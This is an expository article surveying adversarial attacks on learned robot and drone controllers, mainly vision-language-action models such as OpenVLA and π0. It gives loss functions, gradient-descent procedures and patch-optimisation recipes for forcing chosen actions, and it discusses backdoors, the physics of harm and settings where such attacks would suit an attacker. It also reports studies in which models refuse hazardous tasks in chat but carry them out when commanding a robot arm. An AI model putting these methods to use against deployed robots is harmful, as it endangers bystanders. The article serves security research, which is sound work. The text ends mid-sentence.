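# Adversarial inputs that make robot and drone controllers perform a chosen action

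## Learned controllers and adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gives an output its operator does not want. Such an input can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. When the model controls a robot arm or a drone, the result is a movement, and an attacker who knows which movement would do harm can search for an input that produces it.

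In 2013, researchers first showed that changes too faint for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Within a few years, others had printed patterns that fooled a classifier when it saw them through a camera. Researchers working on robots later adopted both techniques.

These attacks target a policy, the learned function that maps a robot's observations to its next action or actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, and is then trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The running example here is OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (*OpenVLA*, 2024) trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes and released in full, including its weights. It became the usual test subject because it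 was open. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *AttackVLA*, a benchmark of attacks on VLAs, that most earlier attack papers tested only OpenVLA, and only in simulation.

### One control step

OpenVLA receives an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and a camera image of the table at 224 by 224 pixels. Two vision encoders turn small squares of the image into vectors, and a projector converts those vectors into the format that the language model, Llama 2, uses for words. Llama 2 then produces the output one symbol at a time. The symbols represent robot movements instead of the pieces of words a chatbot would produce. Seven symbols make up one action: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one for the gripper.

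Movement is continuous but a language model's symbols are discrete, so the designers divided each of the seven dimensions into 256 bins. For each dimension, the bins evenly divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. Each bin has its own symbol, called an action token, which replaces one of the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary. On a scale from −1 to +1, one bin is a little under 0.008 wide. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, one of the earliest studies of attacks on VLAs, that shifting the output into the neighbouring bin has almost no physical effect. An attack has to move the output a long way along the scale. The binning also limits the size of any single action, since no token stands for a movement outside the range taken from the training data.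 An attacker therefore has to do harm with movements of ordinary size, made in the wrong direction or at the wrong moment.

Turning the seven numbers into motor commands takes two steps. According to the OpenVLA model card, the user must first rescale them with statistics for the particular robot and dataset, which gives a requested displacement of the hand. A conventional controller, with no learned components, then calculates the torque each joint needs to move the hand there. Zhu, Wong and colleagues (2020) describe this layer for a widely used simulator in *robosuite*. The controller runs much faster than the policy. *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026) reports a controller of this kind running at 500 cycles per second on a real Franka arm, whereas OpenVLA produces about six actions per second on a high-end consumer graphics card. A robot that combined the two would run about eighty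 controller cycles for each policy action.

After the arm moves, the next photograph shows a changed scene and becomes the policy's next observation. This is called closed-loop operation because each action changes what the policy observes next. A rollout is one run of a task from start to finish. OpenVLA keeps no record of earlier images, so an altered object that stays in view affects every decision afresh.

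The control loop can help or hinder an attacker. An early error can move the arm into positions where later errors are more likely, but the policy can also bring the hand back on course. Single-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the outcome of a rollout, and *OpenVLA* gives an example that involves no attacker. A version of the model compressed to 8-bit precision predicted actions about as accurately as the original on recorded data, but its success rate on real tasks was 58.1%, compared with 71.3% for the original. The compressed model ran at only 1.2 actions per second, too slow for the robot's usual timing. When the researchers made the robot finish each action before the model computed the next, for every version of the model, the gap disappeared.

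### Three kinds of output

An attack has to work on the values the network computes, and the kind of value differs between policies. With action tokens, the network assigns a probability to each of the 256 bins in a dimension and chooses the most likely one. An attacker who can read those probabilities can tell how close a desired bin is to being chosen.

Other policies predict the action values directly. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, replaced OpenVLA's output layer with a small network that outputs real numbers, and trained it to minimise the absolute difference from the demonstrated action. Each action is seven numbers that change smoothly as the image changes, with no bins or probabilities. They also had the model compute actions for eight time steps in a single pass. The full method raised average success on a standard set of simulated tasks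 from 76.5% to 97.1% and produced actions 26 times as fast.

Several consecutive actions predicted at once form an action chunk. Tokens and regressed values can both come in chunks, but diffusion and flow matching, the remaining methods, generate a whole chunk by refining random noise. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, begin with random numbers in the shape of an action sequence. A network conditioned on the camera images estimates how much of the sequence is noise, the sampler removes some of it, and the process repeats until a usable sequence remains. Flow matching is a close relative. In the model that Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe, the network takes the current noisy chunk A and the observation o and returns a direction of change v. The sampler then applies

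A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

ten times. The observation consists of two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and the result is a chunk of 50 actions, or one second of movement at the model's top rate of 50 per second. (Black and colleagues also use "action token" for each continuous slot in the chunk. Here the term always means a discrete symbol.)

The output now depends on the starting noise as well as the image, so an input that produces the chosen movement with one noise sample may fail with the next. The robot also does not use new camera images while it executes a chunk of actions. Kim, Finn and Liang's robot executes all eight actions before using a new image, while Chi and colleagues' robot executes only part of the predicted sequence. A single corrupted observation can therefore affect several actions in a row, but the attacker has fewer opportunities to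 intervene.

All of these designs remain in use. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) also study a newer family, world action models, which link the choice of action to a prediction of how the scene will change. The model they optimise their patch against outputs chunks of 32 actions, each with seven dimensions, as in OpenVLA.

### Demonstrations and rewards

The VLAs described so far learned from demonstrations by behavioural cloning. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and training then reduces the difference between the policy's action and the person's action at each recorded observation. In reinforcement learning, the policy instead acts and receives a reward, and training increases its expected total reward. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes both objectives. Its reinforcement learning objective is to maximise the expected number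 of time steps at which the goal holds. It trains by imitation instead, because a reward that arrives only on success makes reinforcement learning difficult.

In practice, the methods differ in which situations the training covers. Demonstrations mostly show people doing the task well, and Black and colleagues note that high-quality data alone does not teach a policy to recover from mistakes, because it contains few of them. A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes. It may therefore cope better after an attacker pushes it off course, but the training method does not guarantee this, and it would need to be tested.

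Reinforcement-learned policies and VLAs otherwise look much alike from outside. *Sim2Real Transfer for Reinforcement Learning without Dynamics Randomization* (2020) describes a learned policy that makes a decision about every 50 milliseconds, on top of the same kind of torque controller, whose loop takes 5 milliseconds or less. The two approaches can also be combined, as in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), which uses OpenVLA, including its tokens, as the base for its study of reinforcement learning. After training, both kinds of policy are fixed networks that map observations to actions. The early attacks on reinforcement-learned policies, discussed under the steering of trajectories, are therefore relevant to VLAs too.

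### How an adversarial input works

During training, a computer calculates how the error would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly, and then adjusts the weights. The same calculation, extended back to the input, shows how the output would change if each pixel's colour values changed slightly. These sensitivities make up the gradient with respect to the input, which has 150,528 entries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, one for each colour value. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and chooses a loss function that measures how far the output is from the one the attacker wants. The attacker then repeatedly shifts the image a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

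Without some limit, the attacker could replace the whole image, so researchers restrict what may change. One restriction is on the size of the change. Li and colleagues write the altered input as x + δ, where the perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. If p is infinity, no single pixel value may change by more than ε; if p is 2, the limit applies to the perturbation's overall magnitude. Such a perturbation can change every pixel without a person noticing.

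The other restriction is on area, so an adversarial patch can use any colours but only inside a bounded region of the image. People can see the patch, although they may mistake it for a sticker or packaging. The choice between a faint perturbation and a patch depends mostly on what the attacker can access. To add a perturbation across the whole frame, the attacker must alter the image data between the camera and the policy. A patch can lie on the table, which is why Wang and colleagues chose patches for their robot experiments. Some attacks leave the image alone and add optimised text to the instruction, which is also an input.

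An untargeted attack aims to cause any error, whereas a targeted attack aims to cause one specified action or behaviour. Papers don't all use the terms this way. Wang and colleagues call an attack targeted when it pushes chosen dimensions of the action towards chosen values. Li and colleagues use the word only for attacks that cause long sequences of actions to accomplish something the attacker specified, so they class all the earlier attacks, including Wang's, as untargeted. Liu and colleagues call an attack targeted when the attacker selects which object the robot will fail to handle, without specifying a wrong movement. Figures reported for "targeted" attacks may therefore measure different things.

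### Access, and attacks of another kind

An attacker needs the policy's parameters to compute its gradients. Having those parameters is called white-box access, and anyone can download OpenVLA's. Without the victim's parameters, an attacker can optimise the input on a different model and hope that it also works on the victim, which is called a transfer attack. Liu and colleagues set a strict condition in which the attacker has full access to the substitute model but uses none of the victim's parameters, gradients or rollouts during optimisation. In a query attack, the attacker uses no gradients from any model, but submits inputs to the victim, observes the response and adjusts the inputs. Public base models blur these categories somewhat. *OpenVLA* shows that a user can adapt the model to a new task by training only 1.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning would, so a privately adapted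 copy may stay close to the public weights.

All three levels concern run-time inputs to a trained policy that the attacker does not modify. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead adds altered examples to the training data, each pairing a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, and the finished policy acts normally until the trigger appears. Li and colleagues argue that backdoors suit targeted manipulation better than run-time attacks do, because the policy can learn a new behaviour during training, while a run-time attacker must find the behaviour in a network that never learned it. Their backdoor made three VLAs carry out the attacker's sequence in 58.4% of simulated trials on average. Because the attack relied on corrupted training data, this result is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could steer a policy trained on honest data.

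Tampering with commands after the policy has issued them is a different problem from adversarial inputs. In robosuite, the low-level controller accepts commands from a policy or from a person with a hand-held device, and converts them into torque. Someone who can forge messages to this controller does not need to deceive the policy, so a more robust policy would not help. The remedies are ordinary computer and network security measures, so the rest of this discussion covers only inputs to the policy.

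### The LIBERO tasks

Most of the recent figures come from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues built it on robosuite to study how robots learn one task after another, and supplied 50 human demonstrations for each task. Attack papers generally use four suites of ten tasks. LIBERO-Spatial varies where the objects are, LIBERO-Object varies which object to move, LIBERO-Goal varies what to do with a fixed set of objects, and LIBERO-Long (also known as LIBERO-10) has tasks with several steps. The simulator measures success by checking whether the final arrangement meets logical conditions, such as one object being inside another.

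A task failure rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot does not complete its assigned task. A rollout counts as a failure whether the arm froze, dropped the object or swung at something it should have avoided. Showing that an attacker controls the robot requires a target match rate, which measures how often the robot did what the attacker specified.

Failure rates under attack also need a baseline. OpenVLA, fine-tuned for each suite, completes 84.7% of rollouts on Spatial but only 53.7% on Long, so it fails nearly half the long tasks without an attack. Newer policies succeed more often, which leaves more room to measure damage, but even an unoptimised patch can disrupt them. In tests by Liu, Lin and colleagues, a random patch cut one policy's average success from 95.5% to 62.25%, and another's only from 99% to 92.25%. For the first policy, almost any unfamiliar patch on the table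 would therefore have caused a good part of the harm that an optimised patch appears to do.

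## What the attacker gains from knowing the action

An attacker who wants a robot to open its gripper, stop or descend already knows the output they need and can write it as a few numbers. They can therefore define the search for an adversarial input exactly and recognise success without any expertise. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous substance, by contrast, usually doesn't know the answer.

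*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems that arise in attacks on chatbots because there is no specific target output. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, so nobody can write a loss function for it. Attackers instead optimise a proxy, such as the probability that the reply opens with a phrase of agreement, but such a reply can still contain nothing useful. It is also hard to check whether an attack has worked. Researchers often use a second language model as a judge, and many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. Untrained people also struggle, since they can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

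An attacker who wants a single robot action can specify it exactly. OpenVLA outputs each action as seven numbers, and "open the gripper" is one value of the seventh. The targeted attack by Wang and colleagues minimises the cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the policy gives more probability to the wanted action token. A low loss therefore means that the policy will probably output the action the attacker wanted, and anyone can confirm this by reading the seven numbers or watching the gripper. Attackers who optimise for the opening phrase of a chatbot's reply use much the same loss, but a low value there means only that the reply will probably begin agreeably.

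Rando and colleagues contrast language models with image classifiers. Extending this contrast to robots is a small inference, because a policy with action tokens is in effect a classifier with 256 classes for each dimension of movement. If a policy outputs real numbers, the attacker can use the distance between its output and the target instead.

Rando and colleagues also mention an attack they regard as trivial, in which someone types a harmful passage and asks the chatbot to repeat it. This is pointless because the attacker learns nothing. Someone attacking a robot may also already know the seven numbers it will output, but may gain a great deal from having a motor carry them out. This difference between chatbots and robots has exceptions. A text model with permission to delete files also turns a known string into an effect, and an attacker who wants a robot to perform a long, unfamiliar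 task may have no target to write down. Even when the attacker can specify the action exactly, the search for an input that produces it can fail because there may be none.

### The same action in different scenes

The attacker wants to cause harm, but no setting of the seven numbers causes harm in every situation. If a robot opens its gripper while holding a 2 kg tool 5 cm above a table, the tool lands with about 1 joule of energy (mass times gravity times height). If the tool is a metre above someone's head, the same command makes it hit with about 20 joules, and if the gripper is empty, nothing falls.

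The effects of other commands also depend on the state. OpenVLA's movements are relative, so "2 cm down" may move the hand through free air or into contact with something, depending on where it starts. A drone can safely descend over a landing pad but not over a crowd.

The gap between action and outcome can be written out. Let δ be the attacker's input, s the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a\* the chosen action. Let h(s, a\*) equal 1 if that action does the intended harm in that state, and 0 if it does not. Then, at any one step,

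P(harm) = Σₛ P(s | δ) · P(a\* | s, δ) · h(s, a\*)

The attacker's loss function and the target match rate both concern the middle term. The last term depends on the site, so the attacker has to estimate it by observing the site or guessing. The first term contains δ because the robot's earlier actions determine which states it reaches, and δ's effect on those actions can defeat the attack. For example, a patch that opened the gripper whenever the patch was in view would stop the robot from ever picking up the tool, even though the target match rate would be close to 100%.

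To make a robot drop a load, an input must not affect the policy's behavior until the robot is carrying something. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, gives a simulated example of a similar interruption, in which the robot approaches an object as instructed and a trigger then opens the gripper and breaks off the manipulation. Because this attack used a backdoor, it does not show that a run-time input could achieve the same timing.

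The robot's state also affects what the policy does without an attack. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task, then handed control to a version trained to suppress it. Some of these edited policies did not turn on a stove when they started from the beginning, but turned it on in nearly every episode when they took over early in the task and in every episode when they took over midway. Testing an input or a defence only from the robot's starting position may therefore not show how the policy will behave later in a task.

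The same experiments show that stopping a robot from completing a task does not necessarily make it safe. A robot can fail to put a bottle on a rack by keeping hold of it or by dropping it. One suppression method cut completion of the forbidden LIBERO tasks to 31.9%, but physical incidents such as drops occurred in 19.9% of episodes, compared with 12.1% for the original policy. The researchers' remedy teaches the arm to stay still and the gripper to stay as it is. They are right to apply it only to tasks where a scripted hold has first passed a check, since an arm that has pinned someone's hand should not hold still.

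An attacker can also keep the robot's normal action and change the scene so that the action causes harm. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who only rearranges objects. Removing an object from a desk, for example, is harmless unless something heavy is resting on it. In a matched control scene, the heavy object stands beside the other one. Across five policies, the robot caused a hazard in 83.4% of the trap scenes on average, and in no more than 1.4% of the control scenes for any policy. The researchers saw the same pattern on physical robots running OpenVLA and π0. They kept only layouts in which the ordinary action sets off the hazard, so the 83.4% figure shows how rarely the policies changed their action, not that most rearrangements are dangerous. People who looked at 30 of the scenes told the hazardous ones from the others with 95.7% balanced accuracy.

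An attacker who knows which action the controller will perform doesn't need expertise to judge the output. The attacker still needs local knowledge and some physical common sense to know when and where that action would hurt someone.

### What refusal training can judge

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests by giving them examples of such requests, but in the attacks considered here the request is harmless. In the example in *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for an apple and the robot hands over a knife. The attacker cannot change the instruction and may only place a printed patch in the camera's view, so a filter that checks instructions would receive only the request for an apple.

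The output gives a filter little more information. The command that drops a tool on someone is the same one that releases an object at the end of every successful placement. A filter based only on this command would have to always allow it or always block it, and if it always blocked it, the robot could never put anything down.

Robey makes the same point about walking in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*: a command to go forward is harmful if a person is in the way and benign if the path is clear. He contrasts this with chatbots, where people tend to regard harmful text as objectively harmful. This is compatible with the view of Rando and colleagues that harmful text is hard to define, because a request for bomb instructions is easy to recognize as bad even when it is hard to tell whether the answer would work. With a robot the difficulty is reversed,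 since anyone can see whether the gripper opened, but no one can tell from the command alone whether it should have.

Adding context to the request can help a model refuse a bad order, but it doesn't help when the policy carries out a good order wrongly. For example, a benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a recycling robot next to a curious child, with an order to ignore the child and crush the trash. The model must judge whether the instruction is undesirable.

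Refusal learned in conversation also carries over poorly to robot control when the order is dangerous. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier language models five hazardous tasks and changed only how the models could respond. The models refused 73% of the time when asked for written instructions, but only 19% of the time when they saw camera images and commanded the gripper positions of a simulated two-armed robot. Giving them a list of the objects in the scene did not help. In 612 such trials on the physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of the time.

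In one task, the robot had to put a can of compressed air on a burner. In the 174 runs where a model complied, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models raise these hazards in text. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the task had started, which is when a harmful gripper command would come. Each task had a single wording and some comparisons rest on few trials, so the rates for individual tasks are rough. The tests also used general-purpose language models that directed a robot turn by turn from unaltered camera images. A policy that goes straight from image to movement seems less likely to refuse.

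Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested policies of that kind in *HazardArena*. They built pairs of scenes that call for the same movement, such as pushing an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket, and trained four VLAs on only the safe versions. As the policies improved at the safe tasks, they also carried out more of the unsafe ones. This would be expected from imitation, because the training data taught the movement but not when to withhold it. When the researchers added demonstrations in which the arm approaches and withdraws without finishing, the policies learned to refuse, but they relied on surface patterns and became unreliable when the safe and unsafe scenes looked or read alike.

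### Force, speed and time to react

A robot or drone of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², so doubling its speed quadruples the energy it can deliver in a collision. The table gives illustrative calculations, not measurements of any product. The last column uses a quarter of a second because people take roughly that long to start responding to something they see.

| Event | Speed at contact | Energy | Distance covered in the last quarter-second |
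|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg tool falls 5 cm | 1 m/s | 1 J | the whole fall |
| 2 kg tool falls 1 m | 4.4 m/s | 20 J | 80 cm |
| Arm with 5 kg effective mass, slow | 0.25 m/s | 0.16 J | 6 cm |
| Same arm, faster | 1 m/s | 2.5 J | 25 cm |
| 1.5 kg drone, fast descent | 10 m/s | 75 J | 2.5 m |

The injury from an impact depends on its energy, the stopping distance, the part of the body hit, and whether an edge or a flat surface makes contact. The average force is roughly the energy divided by the stopping distance, so 20 joules absorbed over 1 cm means about 2,000 newtons, and over 10 cm about 200. A slow arm with almost no kinetic energy can still injure someone by clamping their hand against a table with steady force, so speed limits address only part of the danger.

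At its usual rate, OpenVLA issues one or two actions before a bystander can begin to react. One action is enough to open the gripper, and an emergency stop can't keep a tool from falling once the gripper has released it. Swinging the arm across a table takes many wrong actions in a row, which gives a person more time to intervene and the policy more chances to correct itself.

### Experiments and real incidents

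Researchers carried out the attacks described so far in simulation or on robots under their own control. These experiments show what an adversarial input can do, but not how often anyone has tried to use one on a working robot.

A real attack would be hard to recognise because policies also drop things when nobody is attacking them. When Liu and colleagues let the unmodified policy carry on from the middle of LIBERO-Object tasks, 30.6% of the simulated episodes included a physical incident. An investigator who found a broken load and a patterned coaster would have to show that the policy behaves differently with the coaster in view, which would require the recorded camera images and a copy of the policy. An attack that only rearranged a shelf would leave even less evidence. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that none had occurred.

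Robey's tests come closer to ordinary use because one of his targets was a robot dog on general sale. He attacked it with crafted requests rather than by altering what its camera saw. He judged that the technology did not yet pose a truly catastrophic risk, partly because the robots lacked situational awareness and partly because his attacks on the two physical robots required physical access. The dog relied on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than those Sun and colleagues tested in 2026, so the first reason probably applies less now.

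### Easier ways to do the same harm

One objection is that an attacker who wants a robot to hurt someone has simpler options than an adversarial input. Jamming a drone's radio link requires no knowledge of its policy, although the result depends on how the drone responds to a lost signal. A stolen operator password could be much more useful than any patch if it let the attacker choose both the action and the moment, perhaps while watching through the robot's camera. Someone who can reach the machine can loosen a bolt. A person close enough to place a patch can usually also move a few objects, which required no access to the model in Liu and colleagues' *EnvTrap* trials. This objection seems correct for a lone attacker who wants to cause one injury.

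An attack that uses a placed object requires no network connection or password, and nobody has to touch the robot. The patch that Huang and colleagues describe could pass for a coaster. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a textured sphere 3 cm across, placed in the robot's workspace, to make a policy's grasps fail. That attack only disrupts the task, so it supports the claim that placing an object is enough to attack a robot, but not the claim that an attacker can choose the robot's action. The person who places the object does not need to understand it or stay to watch. A pattern that works on one copy of a policy may also work on other copies in similar surroundings, whereas loosening a bolt affects only one machine.

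The attacker still needs a model to optimise against, which for Huang and colleagues is either the victim model or a substitute. Someone has to obtain that model and run the optimisation beforehand, even if the person at the scene carries only a coaster. The attack therefore makes most sense where visitors can enter the robot's workspace but can't access its network, as in a hospital ward or a shop, and where the robot runs a policy that anyone can download.

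## Searching for an input that produces a chosen action

A controller simple enough to solve by hand shows how the search works. Suppose a drone sets its forward speed from a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear controller multiplies each of the 10,000 values by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

v = w·x + b

Here x is the list of pixel values, w the list of weights and b a constant. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε gets the largest increase in speed by brightening every pixel with a positive weight and darkening every pixel with a negative one. All the changes then push the speed the same way, and the total shift is

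ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₀₀₀|)

If every weight has size 0.001, the sum in brackets is 10, so a shift of 0.5 m/s needs ε = 0.05. That is a twentieth of the brightness range, about as much as the grain in a slightly noisy photograph.

Random changes of the same size shift the output far less, because they mostly cancel out. The typical shift is 0.05 × 0.001 × √10,000, or 0.005 m/s, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. With equal weights, the attacker's shift exceeds the typical random one by a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs, so the gap grows with image resolution. For the 150,528 colour values that OpenVLA receives, the factor would be nearly 400. A policy that works well on noisy images may therefore still be easy to attack.

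A patch changes fewer pixels by a larger amount. If the attacker controls 5% of this image and that area was mid-grey, each of the 500 pixels can change by 0.5, which shifts the speed by 0.25 m/s. For a shift of 0.5 m/s, the patch would have to cover 10% of the image.

Linear controllers also have two properties that help the attacker and that neural networks lack. The shift in speed is proportional to the change to the input, so the attacker can scale the change to select any speed within reach. The same perturbation also produces the same shift on every camera frame, so the attacker can reuse it, although it only adds a constant to the speed and does not hold the speed at a chosen value.

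### Projected gradient descent

In a neural network, the effect of a pixel depends on all the others, so no single list of weights describes it. For very small changes, though, the network is close to linear, with the gradient in place of w. Projected gradient descent applies the linear solution in many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ ← Π(δ − α · sign(∇L(δ)))

L is the loss and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, as in the drone example. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge. The range is ±ε around the original image for a faint perturbation and every valid colour for a patch. Some researchers replace the sign step with an optimiser normally used for training networks, but otherwise follow the same procedure.

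One step solves the linear problem exactly, but with a network, the search can stop at a mediocre input while a much better one exists. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the policy is safe. In *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) attacked a simulated robot that lifts a block. Giving the search five times as many steps, with the same limit on the perturbation, lowered the robot's success rate from 94% to 66%.

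The damage also need not grow in proportion to ε. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) optimised a patch against the flow-matching model π0 while limiting how far each pixel could change from its starting colour. With a limit of 0.05, the patch made the robot fail in at most 8% of the tasks it could otherwise do. With a limit of 0.1, it failed in 97%. Tae and Lee attribute the jump to how errors grow inside the model. Part of it may also come from measuring only whether the robot completes the task, because a grasp tolerates a small error but fails completely beyond a certain point.

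### A loss for each kind of output

For action tokens, the attacker first converts the chosen action into its bins. The loss is the cross-entropy, averaged over the set J of movement dimensions that the attacker wants to control:

L = −(1/|J|) · Σ log p(z\*ⱼ | x + δ, instruction), summed over j in J

where z\*ⱼ is the wanted token for dimension j. If the policy gives that token a probability of 1%, its contribution is 4.6. At 50% it is 0.69, and above that no other bin can be more likely, so a policy that always takes the most likely token must choose this one.

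Each token OpenVLA outputs depends on the ones before it, so an attack on the first dimension can disturb the other six, even though the loss doesn't include them.

Cross-entropy also ignores the distance between the wanted action and the other likely ones. If the wanted token has a probability of 10%, the loss is the same whether the remaining 90% is on the next bin or at the opposite end of the scale, even though the robot would do almost exactly what the attacker wanted in the first case and the reverse in the second.

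When a policy outputs real numbers, the squared error solves this problem:

L = ‖π(x + δ) − a\*‖²

where π(x + δ) is the policy's action for the altered image and a\* is the chosen one. For a chunk, the attacker adds up the error over all its actions. The output will rarely equal the target exactly, so anyone who wants to know whether the attack worked has to decide how close is close enough.

### Policies that remove noise in steps

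Diffusion and flow matching complicate the squared error, because the attacker's computer must work backwards through every denoising step to find the gradient. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a loss that involves one step at a time. They take the target action sequence, add noise, and give the result to the network together with the altered image. The network should estimate the noise, and the loss measures its error:

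L = average over k of ‖ε̂(a\* + nₖ, k, x + δ) − nₖ‖²

Here k is a randomly drawn denoising step, nₖ is noise at that step's strength, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of that noise. When the loss is low, removing the estimated noise leads to the target action, so the altered image makes the sampler more likely to produce that action.

On the block-lifting task, a targeted attack through the whole chain took about 67 seconds to compute, and the robot succeeded in 52% of trials. Shortening the chain to eight steps cut the time to about 6 seconds and the robot's success rate to 24%. The one-step loss took 1.3 seconds and cut the success rate to 2%. Even 1.3 seconds is slow for a robot that acts several times a second, but a simulator can be paused while the attack is computed.

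Surprisingly, searching for an input that produced a target action stopped the task more reliably than searching for one that caused any error, possibly because a fixed target gives the search a consistent direction. With the same kind of loss, the search for any error left the robot succeeding 62% of the time. The target was the maximum value in every dimension of the action. The reported results are task success rates, so they don't show how closely the arm followed the target. All the experiments were in simulation.

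Chen and colleagues drew the denoising step at random, whereas Tae and Lee studied which steps matter. Their attack is untargeted. They optimise a patch to maximise the difference between the direction of change v that π0 computes for the ordinary image and the one it computes for the patched image, starting from the same noise. The patch sits on the gripper, fills about 2% of the wrist camera's view, and stays in view during all ten denoising steps, whichever steps the loss includes.

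Patches optimised for any one of the first six steps made almost every task fail, while those optimised for one of the last four had almost no effect. Including several steps in the loss made the patches less effective. A patch optimised for the first step alone made 99.8% of the tasks fail, compared with 77.5% for the first three steps together and 79.7% for the first five.

An early error has more time to spread, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. To check this, Tae and Lee gave the network the patched image at a single early step and the ordinary image from then on. The difference in v shrank at first and then grew about threefold, even though the patch was no longer in the image.

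This explains why early steps matter but not why adding steps weakens the patch. Tae and Lee attribute the weakening to conflicting gradients. A pixel change that increases the error at the first step may reduce it at the last, so the contributions partly cancel when added. Over all ten steps, the combined gradient was only 45% as strong as it would have been if the separate gradients had agreed. Tae and Lee then applied a method that removes the conflicting parts of the gradients before adding them. Patches for the first three or five steps now broke every task, but a patch for all ten broke only 31%, up from 15%. Conflict therefore explains the weakening over a few steps but only part of it over ten.

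These findings cast doubt on π0's reputation for robustness. Tae and Lee adapted an earlier attack that pushes the final action away from its normal value, and it made π0 fail only 13.2% of its tasks. A patch of the same size with a different loss made it fail nearly all of them, so the low figure came from the choice of loss. π0's successor, π0.5, needed a patch twice as wide.

Whether the first step is also the best place to aim for a chosen action remains open. An untargeted attacker benefits from any error that grows, whereas a targeted attacker needs the growing error to end at a particular value. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *UniTexture*, attacked π0.5 with a targeted loss that, like the one for diffusion, draws the noise level at random. They take a demonstrated chunk of actions and overwrite one movement dimension with the attacker's value throughout, which gives the target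 chunk A\*. They then mix it with noise n and compare the network's direction of change with the direction that leads to A\*. Written in the same form as the sampler for π0, the loss for dimension j is

L = average over the chunk of [v(τA\* + (1 − τ)n, x + δ)ⱼ − (A\* − n)ⱼ]²

where τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished chunk. Only the chosen dimension counts, so the attack leaves the others to change as they may.

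### One patch for many frames

All of these losses concern one image, but a robot receives a new image for every decision. An attacker who controls the camera feed could compute a new perturbation each time. Someone who leaves an object on a table has to find one pattern that works throughout the task, so the search minimises an average:

minimise over δ: average over frames x and placements T of L(π(T(x, δ)), a\*)

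The frames usually come from recorded rollouts. T inserts the patch into each frame, with random distortions that imitate changes in viewpoint. In Wang and colleagues' procedure, the computer samples a few frames, updates the patch on them several times, and then samples others. The repeated updates make the search steadier, although the benefit levels off.

Dai and colleagues repaint an object instead of adding a flat patch. This requires a differentiable renderer, a program that draws the object and calculates how each image pixel depends on each point of the object's surface. The gradient can then pass from the robot's action back to the paint. Before the search, they adjust the renderer's lighting and materials until an unaltered object looks as it does in the simulator. Otherwise the search might produce paint that relies on rendering flaws no real camera would show.

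A fixed pattern has to work on every frame, so it can be less effective than one computed for each frame, and the difference depends on the task. Chen and colleagues compared a perturbation computed anew for each image with a fixed one computed beforehand. For a robot moving a can, the per-image perturbation reduced the success rate from 92% to 0%, and the fixed one reduced it to 8%. For a robot lifting a block, the per-image perturbation reduced the success rate from 100% to 2%, but the fixed one reduced it only to 94%.

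Their patches, which covered about 5% of the image, gave equally mixed results. The optimised patch cut the success rate of one version of the can-moving policy from 98% to 16%, while a random patch left it at 90%. A block-lifting policy still succeeded every time. On a tool-hanging task, the optimised patch cut one policy's success rate from 86% to 2%, but a random patch also cut it to 12%. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) studies such universal perturbations on several other kinds of policy trained by behavioural cloning.

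The patch may also work on tasks that the attacker's frames did not include. Tae and Lee optimised theirs only on frames from LIBERO-Spatial, and it made π0 fail over 99% of the tasks in each of the other three suites. It probably helped that all four suites use the same simulated arm and that the patch always appeared in the same place in the wrist camera's view.

Averaging over frames leaves two problems. With a single target, the search optimizes for the same action in every frame, so it gives no control over timing, which an attacker needs to make the robot drop a load. The frames also come from undisturbed rollouts, so once the patch has moved the arm somewhere unusual, the policy receives images unlike any used in the search, and the patch may stop working.

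### Three objectives for OpenVLA

The most detailed results on individual movement dimensions come from Wang and colleagues, who presented them at a computer vision conference in October 2025. They designed their untargeted attacks to cause large errors, because shifting a token to a neighbouring bin barely changes the movement. As a baseline, they included the usual classifier attack, which lowers the probability of the correct token and accepts any other.

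Their Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack takes distance into account. For each chosen dimension, it finds the end of the scale farthest from the correct value. If the correct value is +0.2, that is −1. It then computes a "soft" action, the average position of all the bins weighted by their probabilities, and minimises

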